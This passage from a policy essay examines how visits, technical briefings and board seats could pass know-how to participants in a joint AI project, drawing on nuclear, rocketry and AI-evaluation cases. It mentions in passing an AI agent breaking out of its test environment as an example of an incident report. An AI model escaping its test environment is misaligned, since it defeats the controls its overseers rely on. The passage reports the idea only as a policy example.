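The first two kinds are relational tacit knowledge, which a host could put into a sentence. Visitors can therefore learn them in conversation, if somebody realizes that they matter. Visitors usually pick up the other kinds by watching the work or joining in.

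The visits also gave the Glasgow group confidence in the Russian result. They did not see a high reading during their few days in Moscow, but they believed the result because they saw how carefully the Russians worked. This confidence kept them going through months of failure. Collins suggested that scientific papers should report how many attempts a result took, so that others know how long to persist. A delegate could bring home that number in one sentence. If engineers at home heard that the host needed forty failed runs to get a method working, they would know not to give up after five.

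Visits may not have been the only way to learn how to repeat the Russian measurements. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had repeated them independently, using tungsten wire. Glasgow might therefore have succeeded without Checkhov's help, but taken longer.

### A year rather than a week

Both of Collins's cases concern a single device or measurement. Scientists who ran exchanges thought learning a whole field took a year or more. Louis Rosen, who directed a large accelerator for basic physics at Los Alamos, toured China for four weeks in 1981, and Vice Premier Fang Yi asked him how he would bring Chinese science level with the West. Siegfried Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Rosen advised Fang to pick hundreds of gifted young scientists and engineers every year and send them to leading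 institutions abroad for at least twelve months, long enough to immerse themselves in the work and understand the social and political conditions in which science does well.

Fang then asked whether Rosen would take some of them, and Rosen persuaded Washington to let him. One of the first, Sun Zuxun, spent a year at the accelerator and later returned several times to study nuclear safeguards, the measurements and accounts that show whether nuclear material has gone missing. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories to work on safeguards. Hecker credits this group, led by Sun, with laying the foundation of China's safeguards system. They started with the accounts of the country's two nuclear power plants.

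This resembles the case of the South African laboratory heads who trained at Argonne, and it suggests that a few people on long placements can start a new line of work at home. But the Americans set out to teach China safeguards. A host that wanted to keep its methods to itself would either not offer such placements or keep the visitors away from the main work.

A study of Italian companies once seemed to show that shorter trips could also have lasting effects. From 1952 to 1958, an American aid programme sent Italian managers to visit companies in the United States and supplied other Italian companies with modern machines. UCLA Economics' *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer* says the trips combined formal training, seminars and informal company visits. An unexpected budget cut excluded some companies from the programme, and Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects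 of Management and Technology Transfers*, compared them with those that took part. She reported that companies whose managers went on the trips performed better for at least fifteen years, while the gains from new machines levelled off.

The *American Economic Review* has since retracted the paper, so its results cannot count as evidence. Unfortunately, its design would have suited the question well. Laboratories that arrange visits are usually keener and more capable than those that don't, which makes it hard to tell what the visits achieved. A budget cut that excluded some companies could have separated the effect of the visits from the effect of those differences. Collins's cases have no such comparison group.

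### What the weapons scientists saw

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists began visiting each other's sites around 1980. These visits are more like a delegate's tour than the Glasgow experiments are, because they were short and both sides had secrets to keep. Most public information about them comes from Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. He took part in the exchanges and still thinks they were right, so his judgment of their value calls for some caution, but he gives a detailed account of who went where.

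The contacts began at a banquet in Washington in January 1979, where Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, told the Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang that he was interested in "defense science". Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. He was then invited to China. Agnew soon left Los Alamos to run a company, and in 1982 he became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, where his hosts let him move about freely.

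Agnew walked through the tunnels, watched the drilling, and asked for pieces of the rock, which he took home for Los Alamos to analyse. The Americans wanted to know how well the ground at Lop Nur carried the shock of an explosion, because that would help them judge the size of Chinese tests from the readings of distant earthquake detectors. Someone without Agnew's background would probably not have asked for the rock. His hosts asked him many questions about American weapons, and by his own account he told them very little. He brought back a request for help with electronic locks for weapons, which Washington refused.

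In June 1990, John Hopkins, who led the weapons programme at Los Alamos, and four others visited Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. The two sides had planned the trip for 1989 but postponed it after the suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. Only Hopkins and his wife, a chemist, were full-time weapons scientists. The other three had weapons credentials but worked with American intelligence on foreign programmes. Hecker says the Chinese knew this and still gave them extraordinary access.

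A Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American weapons laboratories, in February 1994. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for Hopkins's access to Lop Nur, but the US Department of Energy refused. Hecker went to China in March and again in October, when he and four colleagues visited the main weapons centre at Mianyang. Both sides gave talks on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and on environmental work, and the Chinese also covered shock waves, lasers and accelerators. The Americans toured laboratories, some hidden in the hills, and talked with their hosts over meals.

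By then the Americans had concluded from earlier conversations that Chinese designers put reliability first and depended on careful handling for safety. The weapons apparently lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident. At Mianyang, Hecker found the equipment primitive, but the staff had kept track of American, Russian and French plans for maintaining weapons without tests. They told him they wanted to do a few more tests before China signed a ban.

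On 7 October 1994, while Hecker's group was in China, the Chinese tested the principles of a more advanced warhead at Lop Nur. The visitors had met the right people and had long, friendly conversations with them, but their hosts did not tell them about the test. This is discouraging for a participant that hopes to use tours to check what a host is doing.

What the Chinese learned is harder to establish. Hecker thinks they cared less about particular technical facts than about how American laboratories find good people, organize research and use experiments to check their computer programs. He argues that such facts soon go out of date, while knowing how to run a laboratory does not. China did later rebuild its weapons centre as a research laboratory on American lines, with its own graduate school.

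But the visits were only one possible source of this. The Americans had described their approach widely in public, and Hecker himself credits much of the change in working habits to Chinese scientists who had trained in the West and returned. Russian weapons scientists were also helping. In May 1993, a Russian team worked on experiments in Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors. Most of China's progress came after the American visits stopped, so the visits cannot have been essential to it.

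### The Cox Report

The exchanges ended because of a dispute about spying. In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead, and some information on six others. In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate the transfer of missile technology through satellite launches, and that October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories.

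The Cox committee concluded in its January 1999 report that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons and could use parts of it in its next long-range missiles. The committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory exchange to gather intelligence, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). In March, the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

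Scholars at Stanford University found some of the report's facts wrong and several of its conclusions unwarranted. They complained that readers could not tell how much China had learned from spying and how much from public sources. In April 1999, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern warheads. The panel thought China had more likely used this information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and saw no sign yet that it had improved China's deployed weapons.

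The panel said the information had probably helped China to "focus down critical paths", which makes it search-narrowing information, like the material from Fuchs. But this is evidence about stolen secrets, not about what a visitor can learn on a tour. Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. The Jeremiah panel also treated the visits separately, asking for an assessment of scientific contacts and noting that they could be useful for weapons safety and for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

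A host should distinguish theft from visits, because cancelling tours will not stop a rival from getting the host's secrets through a spy or a hacked computer. A spy may still use a tour to meet staff or learn where the secrets are, but the host can guard against this by vetting and escorting visitors without ending the programme.

### What tighter control cost

Government control had weakened the exchanges well before the Cox Report. After his October 1994 visit, Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, but the State Department restricted the programme to safeguards and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials from six government bodies supervised it, and other American laboratories and Chinese civilian institutes joined. The American weapons scientists could not follow up the research topics they had discussed in China and lost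 the close ties they had built with their Chinese counterparts.

The controlled version still held five large workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and counting nuclear material, which was what the American government most wanted China to learn. Washington had in effect accepted a more limited view of the Chinese weapons programme to reduce the risk of revealing its own methods.

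After the Cox Report, China broke off contact between its weapons institutes and the American laboratories. Starting in 2004, Los Alamos tried to revive the exchange. The Chinese general in charge asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Bush administration officials were willing to say it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial, and the exchange never resumed. The United States lost one of its few ways of learning about the Chinese programme. Hecker also says that Americans cannot be sure how much of China's improved security reached its weapons sites, though elsewhere he is confident that those sites benefited through China's civilian institutes.

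Hecker can describe what the exchanges lost because of control, but nobody can list the secrets that might have leaked under looser control. His account is therefore better evidence of those losses than of whether control was justified.

In later workshops, from 2014 to 2020, Stanford and Chinese nuclear specialists reduced the problem by choosing their subjects carefully. Brandt and Hecker explain that they discussed what kinds of attack a security system should prevent and what it would need to do, and mostly left out how to build one. China could already build whatever it needed, so the Americans gave away little. A joint AI project could similarly show visitors what its safety tests are for while keeping them away from its training software.

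### Touring an AI project

A tour of a data centre would mainly reveal its scale. Suppose a delegate counts 1,000 racks, each holding 72 chips, and knows that each chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. In ninety days the hall could do

1,000 × 72 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 5.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>

operations. This is a limit on what one training run there could use in that time, and outsiders can often make a similar estimate from the building's power supply. It can also mislead, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a fifth as much computing, and the host may use the rest for experiments.

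An engineer who was planning a cluster at home would notice more. She might see how the host cools its machines and lays out the network, and how many spare machines it keeps ready. Knowing this could help a new operator avoid some expensive construction mistakes. She would learn little about training, because the people who watch a run do not need to be in the same building as the chips. The technicians she met in the hall might know nothing about the model, even if they knew a lot about replacing faulty parts.

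The room where engineers watch the run, if the host has one, would be more revealing. The charts on the wall show which measurements the team considers worth watching. A settings panel might show the batch size or the learning rate, and a visitor could remember a few numbers even if the host had taken her phone. Visitors to the laser laboratories couldn't use a camera either, but they could remember what they saw. The host can prevent most of this by clearing the screens or showing an old run, but it would be harder to stop an expert from noticing that the engineers looked worried.

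She would probably not see them deal with a serious problem. Meta reported that only three of the 419 failures in its Llama 3 job needed significant work by hand. If those three came at random over the job's 54 days, a two-hour visit had about one chance in 200 of including one, and a week's stay about one in three. Loss spikes and disappointing test scores would add to the number of problems, but a visitor would still need weeks to watch many decisions, and longer to learn to make them.

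A delegate would learn more by asking questions than by looking, particularly if her own team had already failed at something. The Glasgow physicists made the most of Checkhov because they had a crystal that would not ring. Similarly, a delegate could bring the error curve from a failed run at home and ask what might have caused it. The host's engineer would reveal nothing about the host's model by answering, and might save her team a month. Rules that protect only the host's documents and settings would not cover this. To prevent it, a host would have to tell its engineers not to discuss the participant's own runs.

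The same reasoning applies more strongly to longer contact. If an engineer from the host spent a week at the participant's cluster, she could correct mistakes as they happened, as Checkhov did in Glasgow. If the participant's staff worked at the host's site for a year, that would be the kind of placement Rosen recommended. Forethought's plan puts some sites outside the United States, and local staff there might get the same experience through their ordinary jobs.

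If the host were in the United States, export law would already cover some of this. The US Export Administration Regulations count "visual or other inspection" by a foreign person as a release if it reveals controlled technology, and a conversation can count too. The regulations treat a release to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which may need a licence. The inspection has to reveal something about how to make or use a machine, so merely seeing the machine is not enough. What an inspection reveals depends partly on who is looking, so a host deciding whether a tour needed a licence would have to consider how much each visitor was likely to understand.

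## What technical briefings pass on

Briefings let delegates ask about what they don't know, which a tour of what the host has decided to show may not cover. The state in the opening case gets eight briefings in two years. If each leaves an hour for questions, and each question takes five minutes to ask and answer, the delegates can ask nearly a hundred questions that their engineers at home want answered.

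Questions bring out relational tacit knowledge that a prepared talk would omit. Suppose a participant's training job runs well for a day and then slows down. If a delegate describes the problem, an engineer who has seen it before may name the cause at once. It might be the kind of data program that caused the slowdowns at Hugging Face, which no speaker would think to mention unprompted.

A series of briefings teaches more than a single session of the same total length, because a delegate can take an answer home, have her colleagues try it, and return three months later to ask about what failed. The young physicists in Livermore's bomb design experiment learned in the same way, by sending written questions to experienced designers and working on the replies.

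Direct questions also make it harder for a host to tell the truth but not the whole truth, as one of Collins's laser scientists did. The engineer has to answer, refuse or lie. If she says "no" to a delegate's first four guesses about a method and "I can't discuss that" to the fifth, her refusal probably means the fifth guess is right. A host can avoid this by putting whole topics off limits in advance.

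Asking a question also reveals something about the participant, because a good question describes the problem that prompted it. A state that had promised to stop frontier training could hardly ask about a fault that appears only in very large runs without suggesting that it had broken its promise. Delegates who hide the details of their problem will get vaguer answers.

### What one answer is worth

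Suppose a team has ten possible fixes for a fault in its training method, and exactly one of them works. Each test costs $2 million and takes a week. If the team tests them in random order and stops at the one that works, the expected number of tests is

(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5.

On average, the search therefore costs $11 million and takes 5.5 weeks. A participant that hears the answer needs only one test to confirm it, which saves $9 million and 4.5 weeks. A partial answer still saves a good deal of money and time.

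| What the participant hears | Expected tests | Expected cost | Expected weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | $11 million | 5.5 |
| A guess with an even chance of being right | 3.5 | $7 million | 3.5 |
| Five fixes that failed | 3 | $6 million | 3 |
| The fix that worked | 1 | $2 million | 1 |

On these figures, a guess that an engineer offers over coffee is worth $4 million, though she may think she has given nothing away because she isn't sure of it.

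The saving depends on the participant's resources. A state with ten spare clusters could run all the tests at once and finish in a week for $20 million, so the answer would save it $18 million but no time.

A talk is also worth more to a delegate who can ask questions. If a speaker picks one of twenty equally likely topics, a delegate who can only listen has one chance in twenty of hearing about her team's problem, so the talk is worth $450,000 to her on average. If she can ask about the problem and the engineer answers, it is worth the full $9 million.

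All of this assumes that the right fix is on the list. If it isn't, the team spends $20 million and ten weeks trying ten fixes that all fail, and a stranger who suggests an eleventh may help more than one who rules out nine of the ten.

### The Intelsat 708 review

Chinese rocket engineers were in roughly that position in 1996. On 15 February a Long March 3B rocket veered off course on its first flight and crashed about 22 seconds after lift-off, killing at least six people. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite that the American company Loral had built for Intelsat. Forethought modelled its plan for a joint AI project on that organisation.

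China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, soon had an explanation, but in March the insurers of other launches insisted on an independent review. Most of the public detail about the review comes from the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999), part of the Cox Report. In early April China Great Wall invited Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to chair it. He recruited four of Loral's senior engineers, two people from its competitor Hughes and one from the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace. The other members had retired from General Dynamics, British Aerospace and Intelsat.

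The reviewers met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing and discussed the rocket's inertial measurement unit, which senses the direction the rocket is pointing. Its sensors sit inside nested frames, which motors turn to keep the sensors level as the rocket moves. The Chinese engineers thought the inner frame had failed. The reviewers objected that this did not fully explain the measurements the rocket had sent back during its short flight. They suggested that another part, called the follow-up frame, might have failed or that the feedback circuit might have broken, and they recommended testing all three possibilities.

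The Chinese engineers ran the tests, ruled out their own explanation and traced the failure to an amplifier in the follow-up frame. The reviewers had read the evidence, doubted the official explanation and added two items to the list. They had not known the answer or given the engineers a design for a better part.

The U.S. House Select Committee worried more about the reviewers' method than about the amplifier. It feared that Chinese engineers who had watched Western experts diagnose a failure could make all of China's rockets and missiles more reliable. It also thought that China could adapt this kind of guidance system for a long-range missile. At least three classified government studies reportedly found that the review had harmed national security.

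The Chinese government replied that its own scientists had found the cause independently. It described the fault as poor welding in an electronic part of the follow-up frame, too simple a problem to involve the rocket's design. Both governments therefore placed the fault in the same frame but disagreed about whether the review had led the Chinese engineers to it. The order of events favours the American account, since the Chinese engineers blamed the inner frame before the review and the follow-up frame after it. They would probably have kept looking even if the insurers had never asked for a review, but nobody can say how long they would have taken or whether they would have lost another rocket first.

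China's later launch record doesn't settle the matter either. By October 2003, China had reported 28 successful launches in a row. The reviewers might have contributed to this by teaching Chinese engineers something general about reliability, but China's own efforts could also explain it, since its space industry tightened quality control after the failures of the 1990s.

The committee's fear about method is harder to support than its finding about the frame. Hugging Face's engineers needed years of practice to diagnose faults that way, and they could not have passed on that skill in a few days of meetings. But part of the reviewers' method was a rule that anyone can state, which is to list every fault that fits the data and test each one before choosing among them. The Chinese engineers were not beginners, and an experienced team might well learn that rule from one good demonstration.

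Neither Loral nor Hughes had obtained a licence for the discussions, and the reviewers sent their preliminary report to China Great Wall before any American official had examined it. In a 2002 settlement, Loral agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend another $6 million on its own export controls. In 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty in a settlement that also covered an earlier investigation. The House Select Committee had looked into Hughes's dealings with Chinese engineers after two Long March rockets carrying its satellites exploded, in 1992 and 1995.

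The companies paid these penalties for giving technical help without permission, and they would have been liable even if the Chinese engineers had ignored it, so the sums do not measure what China learned. But they give an idea of how seriously a government can take a conversation. No one in this case had to steal a document or smuggle a part, and the reviewers were mostly trying to satisfy insurers.

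### Monitors in the room

In the autumn of 1998, before the Cox committee had finished its work, Congress responded with a defence act that returned the licensing of satellite exports to the State Department. The act also requires Americans who help investigate a failed launch abroad to get a separate licence, and requires Defense Department officials to monitor everything they do in the investigation. Congress evidently concluded that a failure review needs closer control than an ordinary sales meeting, even when the same people attend both.

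A joint AI project could copy this rule. Its engineers might speak freely about how they run safety tests but need permission and a monitor before discussing a participant's failed training run. That discussion would closely resemble the one in Palo Alto, with an error curve in place of the rocket's measurements.

The monitor's job would be difficult. To notice that an answer narrows a participant's search, she has to know both the host's secrets and roughly what the participant is attempting. RAND's advice on compartments tries to avoid giving any one person that much knowledge. She also has to act before the engineer finishes the sentence, since RAND's experts thought overhearing a phone call could be enough to steal a valuable idea. If she interrupts only at sensitive moments, the delegates can infer from the interruptions where to look.

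Written questions would make this easier. The participant could submit them a week ahead, and the host could check each answer before giving it. The host would lose little except staff time, but the delegates could not ask follow-up questions, which often uncover knowledge nobody thought to mention. A state that mainly wanted to understand the project's safety could accept that, but one that hoped to learn how to train models would find the briefings much less useful.

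### Locks for nuclear weapons

Sometimes a government wants to pass knowledge to a rival. If another country's nuclear weapon explodes by accident or a rogue officer launches one, the damage may spread beyond that country, so a state with good safety devices has a reason to share them. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when the United States has done so. He focused mainly on permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

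Ding's theory is that whether two countries share a technology depends on how complex it is and on the ties between their engineers. For a simple device, an explanation is enough, and it can leave out everything sensitive about the weapon. A complex device takes tacit knowledge to build and install, so the engineers have to work together closely, and each side risks exposing its own weapons to the other. Ding argues that governments accept that risk only if their engineers already trust each other from cooperating on other things.

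He tested this on four cases, using archives and 20 interviews.

| Receiver | Period | Technology | Ties between engineers | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | Simple locks | Few | Share the idea |
| Russia | 1990s | Complex safety and security systems | Years of joint work between laboratories | Share |
| China | 1990s | Complex locks | Recent and limited | Withhold |
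| Pakistan | After 2001 | Complex locks | Very few | Withhold |

The first locks were electromechanical devices, similar in principle to a combination lock. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan, knowing that word would reach Moscow. American scientists also explained it to Soviet colleagues at conferences. The idea was simple enough for a lawyer to explain. Soviet engineers could certainly design an electrical lock themselves, but they could learn from the speech that the United States thought it worth putting one inside a bomb.

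Later locks differ because designers build them deep into the weapon, so that a thief who tries to bypass one will disable the bomb. An engineer cannot explain how to build such a lock well without also explaining how the weapon works, and cannot adapt it to a foreign weapon without learning how that weapon works.

After the Soviet collapse, American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together, and by the end of 1994 the two governments had agreed to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. Engineers who had spent decades designing weapons for use against each other's countries got used to meeting and solving practical problems together. Ding argues that these relationships made it possible to share technology too complex to explain in a speech.

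American and Chinese engineers had far less time to get to know each other. Hecker describes China as a latecomer to nuclear cooperation that was "eager to learn", but Washington kept the laboratory exchanges narrow and declined to help with modern locks. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. They gave Pakistan equipment and training for guarding its sites but held back the locks. Pakistani officers were also wary of American locks, which might contain a hidden switch that would let Americans disable the weapons.

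Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the engineers' ties from the other differences between these countries. Russia in the 1990s was a new partner that badly needed money, while relations with China were poor after the suppression of the Tiananmen protests. The law also made it difficult to help Pakistan, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States made all four decisions, and the interviews took place long after most of the events. Ding explains why a government gives or withholds help, but not how much the receiver learns. The cases fit his theory well, but they would also fit a simpler one in which governments help countries they trust and the engineers' friendships follow.

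His distinction between simple and complex technology holds up better because it is based on the devices themselves. It resembles the difference between a tip and a skill in AI training. A tip such as "Give each parallel process its own seed" is like the early lock, since a lawyer could read it out at a conference. Judging which small trials to trust is a skill, more like the later locks, and a quarterly briefing could not pass it on.

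RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to AI. It recommends that the United States consider, in its own interest, helping to make Chinese AI safer without making it more capable. It therefore favors talks on risk management and incident reporting over talks on technical matters. But it also describes contact between experts as an investment, since they may need to cooperate later on something more difficult.

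Experts have kept up some of this contact in the nuclear field. Official cooperation between America and China on nuclear security has broken down, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. In July 2026, NTI helped hold two days of unofficial talks at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### Briefings about safety

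A host might hope to solve the problem by limiting briefings to safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined how far this would work. They asked whether cooperation could make AI in general more capable, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets such as weaknesses in national infrastructure, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

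Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and agreeing on protocols to be relatively easy areas. Verification means ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing a training run used. Protocols include common rules for reporting incidents. In both areas, the parties can often work from what they all already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with sensors of a resolution agreed in advance. A briefing could have a similar limit if, for instance, the host agreed to report total computing only to the nearest power of ten. That would answer a question about scale but make it much harder to work out a model's size.

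Testing models is more delicate, because testers who want to know the most a model can do have to draw out its best performance, which they call elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A tester could pass on this four-word technique while discussing only safety.

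A detailed test of a dangerous capability can also help developers who want their model to have it, because they need a way to measure progress. Sharing a test of whether a model makes false statements gives little away, but sharing a test of its ability to attack computer networks may give developers a target and reveal which weaknesses worry the country that wrote it.

Government AI safety institutes already share some of this work. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. An international network of institutes has also run a trial exercise using testing software from two members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Bucknall and colleagues think such general software is unlikely to expose secrets, because it works with many tests and need not contain the sensitive ones. Joint tests are riskier, since the partners may need special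 access to the model.

Institutes can fairly safely share the tools for running tests while keeping the most revealing questions and elicitation methods private. This works between close allies, who can choose to share more. A rival, however, might learn that a model had passed a test without learning how hard the testers had tried to make it fail.

Bucknall and colleagues based their judgments on what each kind of cooperation would require, not on measurements of leaks, and they say that harder areas may still be worth pursuing. Their judgments also depend on how detailed the discussion becomes. For example, they and RAND both regard incident reporting as fairly safe. A report that an AI agent broke out of its test environment warns other countries of a danger, but a report on how engineers found the fault and which three repairs failed would come close to the Intelsat review. Bucknall and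 colleagues therefore say that any agreement on incidents must specify who receives which information.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the closest recent case to a very thorough briefing at a frontier developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though it did get free use of Anthropic's models.

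That is roughly 137 working days. Three delegates who each attended eight one-day briefings would spend 24 days in total and see far less of the data. METR could also ask about information it lacked, week after week.

METR could publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which might have helped readers understand why METR settled on two given such a wide range.

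Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could speed up other developers, is plausible. The data METR saw included how much computing Anthropic used for different kinds of training. A competitor with these figures would know where Anthropic had found extra computing worthwhile, and could skip some of its own experiments. In the invented example of the ten fixes, ruling out half of them saved $5 million, and a large developer makes many such choices in a year. A company also cannot take the figures back after publishing them.

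Even the published conclusion helps competitors a little. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, so a developer that was unsure whether to spend heavily on research agents now has a better reason to do so. But it still has to work out how to use them.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted that Anthropic had removed its analysis of bottlenecks, the things that might stop AI from speeding up research still further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A government deciding how urgently to act would want to see that analysis more than almost anything else. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions if the alternative was no report, but thought Congress should obtain the full version.

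Another Anthropic document shows how much a public summary can leave out. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with what METR had disclosed about the private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that the speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

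Knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether the acceleration was above or below a factor of two would not help a rival train a better model. The uncertainty mattered to governments, though, because Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for an early warning. People who read only the public version of the Risk Report had less reason to suspect this. The host of a joint project could similarly give briefings that were accurate in every sentence but left participants more confident than its own staff were.

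A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic for the complete METR report. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off". Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Byrne argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence, but not a reason to withhold it from a parliament that has to judge the risks.

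Byrne's point is strong as far as the readers are concerned, because members of a parliamentary committee do not train models and could use little of what they read. The danger is that they would pass it on or someone would steal their copy. Anthropic has not publicly explained why a secure reading room would be too risky.

METR's role suggests how a joint project could brief its participants. In October 2025, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic let the evaluators read its report with and without redactions, so they could comment on what the public would not see. In 2026 METR also had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on removed material, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected. Participants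 could appoint evaluators on similar terms. These evaluators would see the evidence but report only their conclusions and how far those depended on secrets.

How much know-how a briefing passes on depends on whom the participants appoint. An evaluator needs to understand training well enough to notice a misleading chart, and anyone who can do that could usually use the chart. METR does not build frontier models, so Anthropic could show METR's staff a great deal without equipping a competitor. The host would have much the same protection if a participant appointed people with no part in its own AI programme. A participant that sent the engineers who run its national cluster could learn the project's methods as well as its risks from the same material.

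## What board deliberations pass on

An evaluator can study the host's evidence and report only a conclusion, but a director has to vote, and can't vote sensibly on a budget without hearing what the money is for. The state in the opening case would therefore learn things on the board that a careful host would leave out of a briefing. As with site visits, the state could use more of what it learned if an engineer advised its director.

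### What a board has to discuss

| Decision | What the board probably hears | What a well-advised director could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | How much computing goes to experiments, the main run and reinforcement learning | Where the host finds extra computing most worthwhile |
| Cluster size | The number and type of chips | The largest run the host could attempt |
| Schedule | Start dates, finish dates and delays | How much time the host allows for faults |
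| Failed run | The cost of repeating it and the cause in outline | A mistake to avoid, and how soon the host gives up on a damaged run |
| Research direction | Two or three options and the managers' arguments for each | Which approaches the host has dropped |
| Senior hire | The job, the candidate and the pay | Which skills the host is short of, and whom to recruit |
| Release | Test results and known weaknesses | How well the host's methods work compared with public ones |

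Some of these figures reveal more together than separately. Suppose the board approves the use of 30,000 chips for 90 days and hears that the run will take 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each chip can do at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the job uses this share of the chips' maximum speed:

10<sup>26</sup> / (30,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 0.43.

The true share is higher if the 90 days include spare time for repairs. An engineer whose own training jobs reach only 25% now knows that similar chips can run at least 1.7 times as fast. She doesn't know how the host does it, but she has good reason to keep working on her software.

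Changes from one budget to the next can be just as useful. If reinforcement learning's share of computing rises from a tenth to a third within a year, the host's managers evidently think it is worthwhile.

Directors may learn the most when a training run fails. A director who is asked to approve $100 million to repeat the run will want to know whether it could fail the same way again, and managers can hardly satisfy her without naming the cause. Managers who want money for one line of research also have to explain why it is better than the alternatives, so the board hears about the alternatives' faults.

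The host could round its figures, show the board a single total for computing, or leave research choices to its managers. All of these protect secrets by giving the board less to govern. A director who sees only the total can approve or reject it, but she can't ask why experiments use most of the chips.

Nearly everything in the table is search-narrowing information, which is already written down in board papers. Directors can also pick up some interactional expertise from hearing managers explain the same problems at meeting after meeting, but probably not much. Four one-day meetings a year for five years come to 20 days, mostly spent with managers, whereas Collins had spent about thirty years among physicists before he could pass for one in writing. Contributory expertise takes practice, which directors do not get, so even a director who had approved ten restarts could not choose which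 checkpoint to use for the next one.

If this is right, states and companies that had a board seat but no staff working on the project should have gained plans and pointers but little skill.

### Britain's seats and Britain's scientists

Britain had governing seats in the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, and staff working in its laboratories. After the war, it kept the seats but no longer had staff in the laboratories.

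Britain could have joined the American atomic bomb project earlier and on better terms. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that by September 1941 Britain had become the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb. Its leaders thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm for President Roosevelt's proposal of a joint project. A year later Britain could not spare the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the minister in charge called its early research "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists in.

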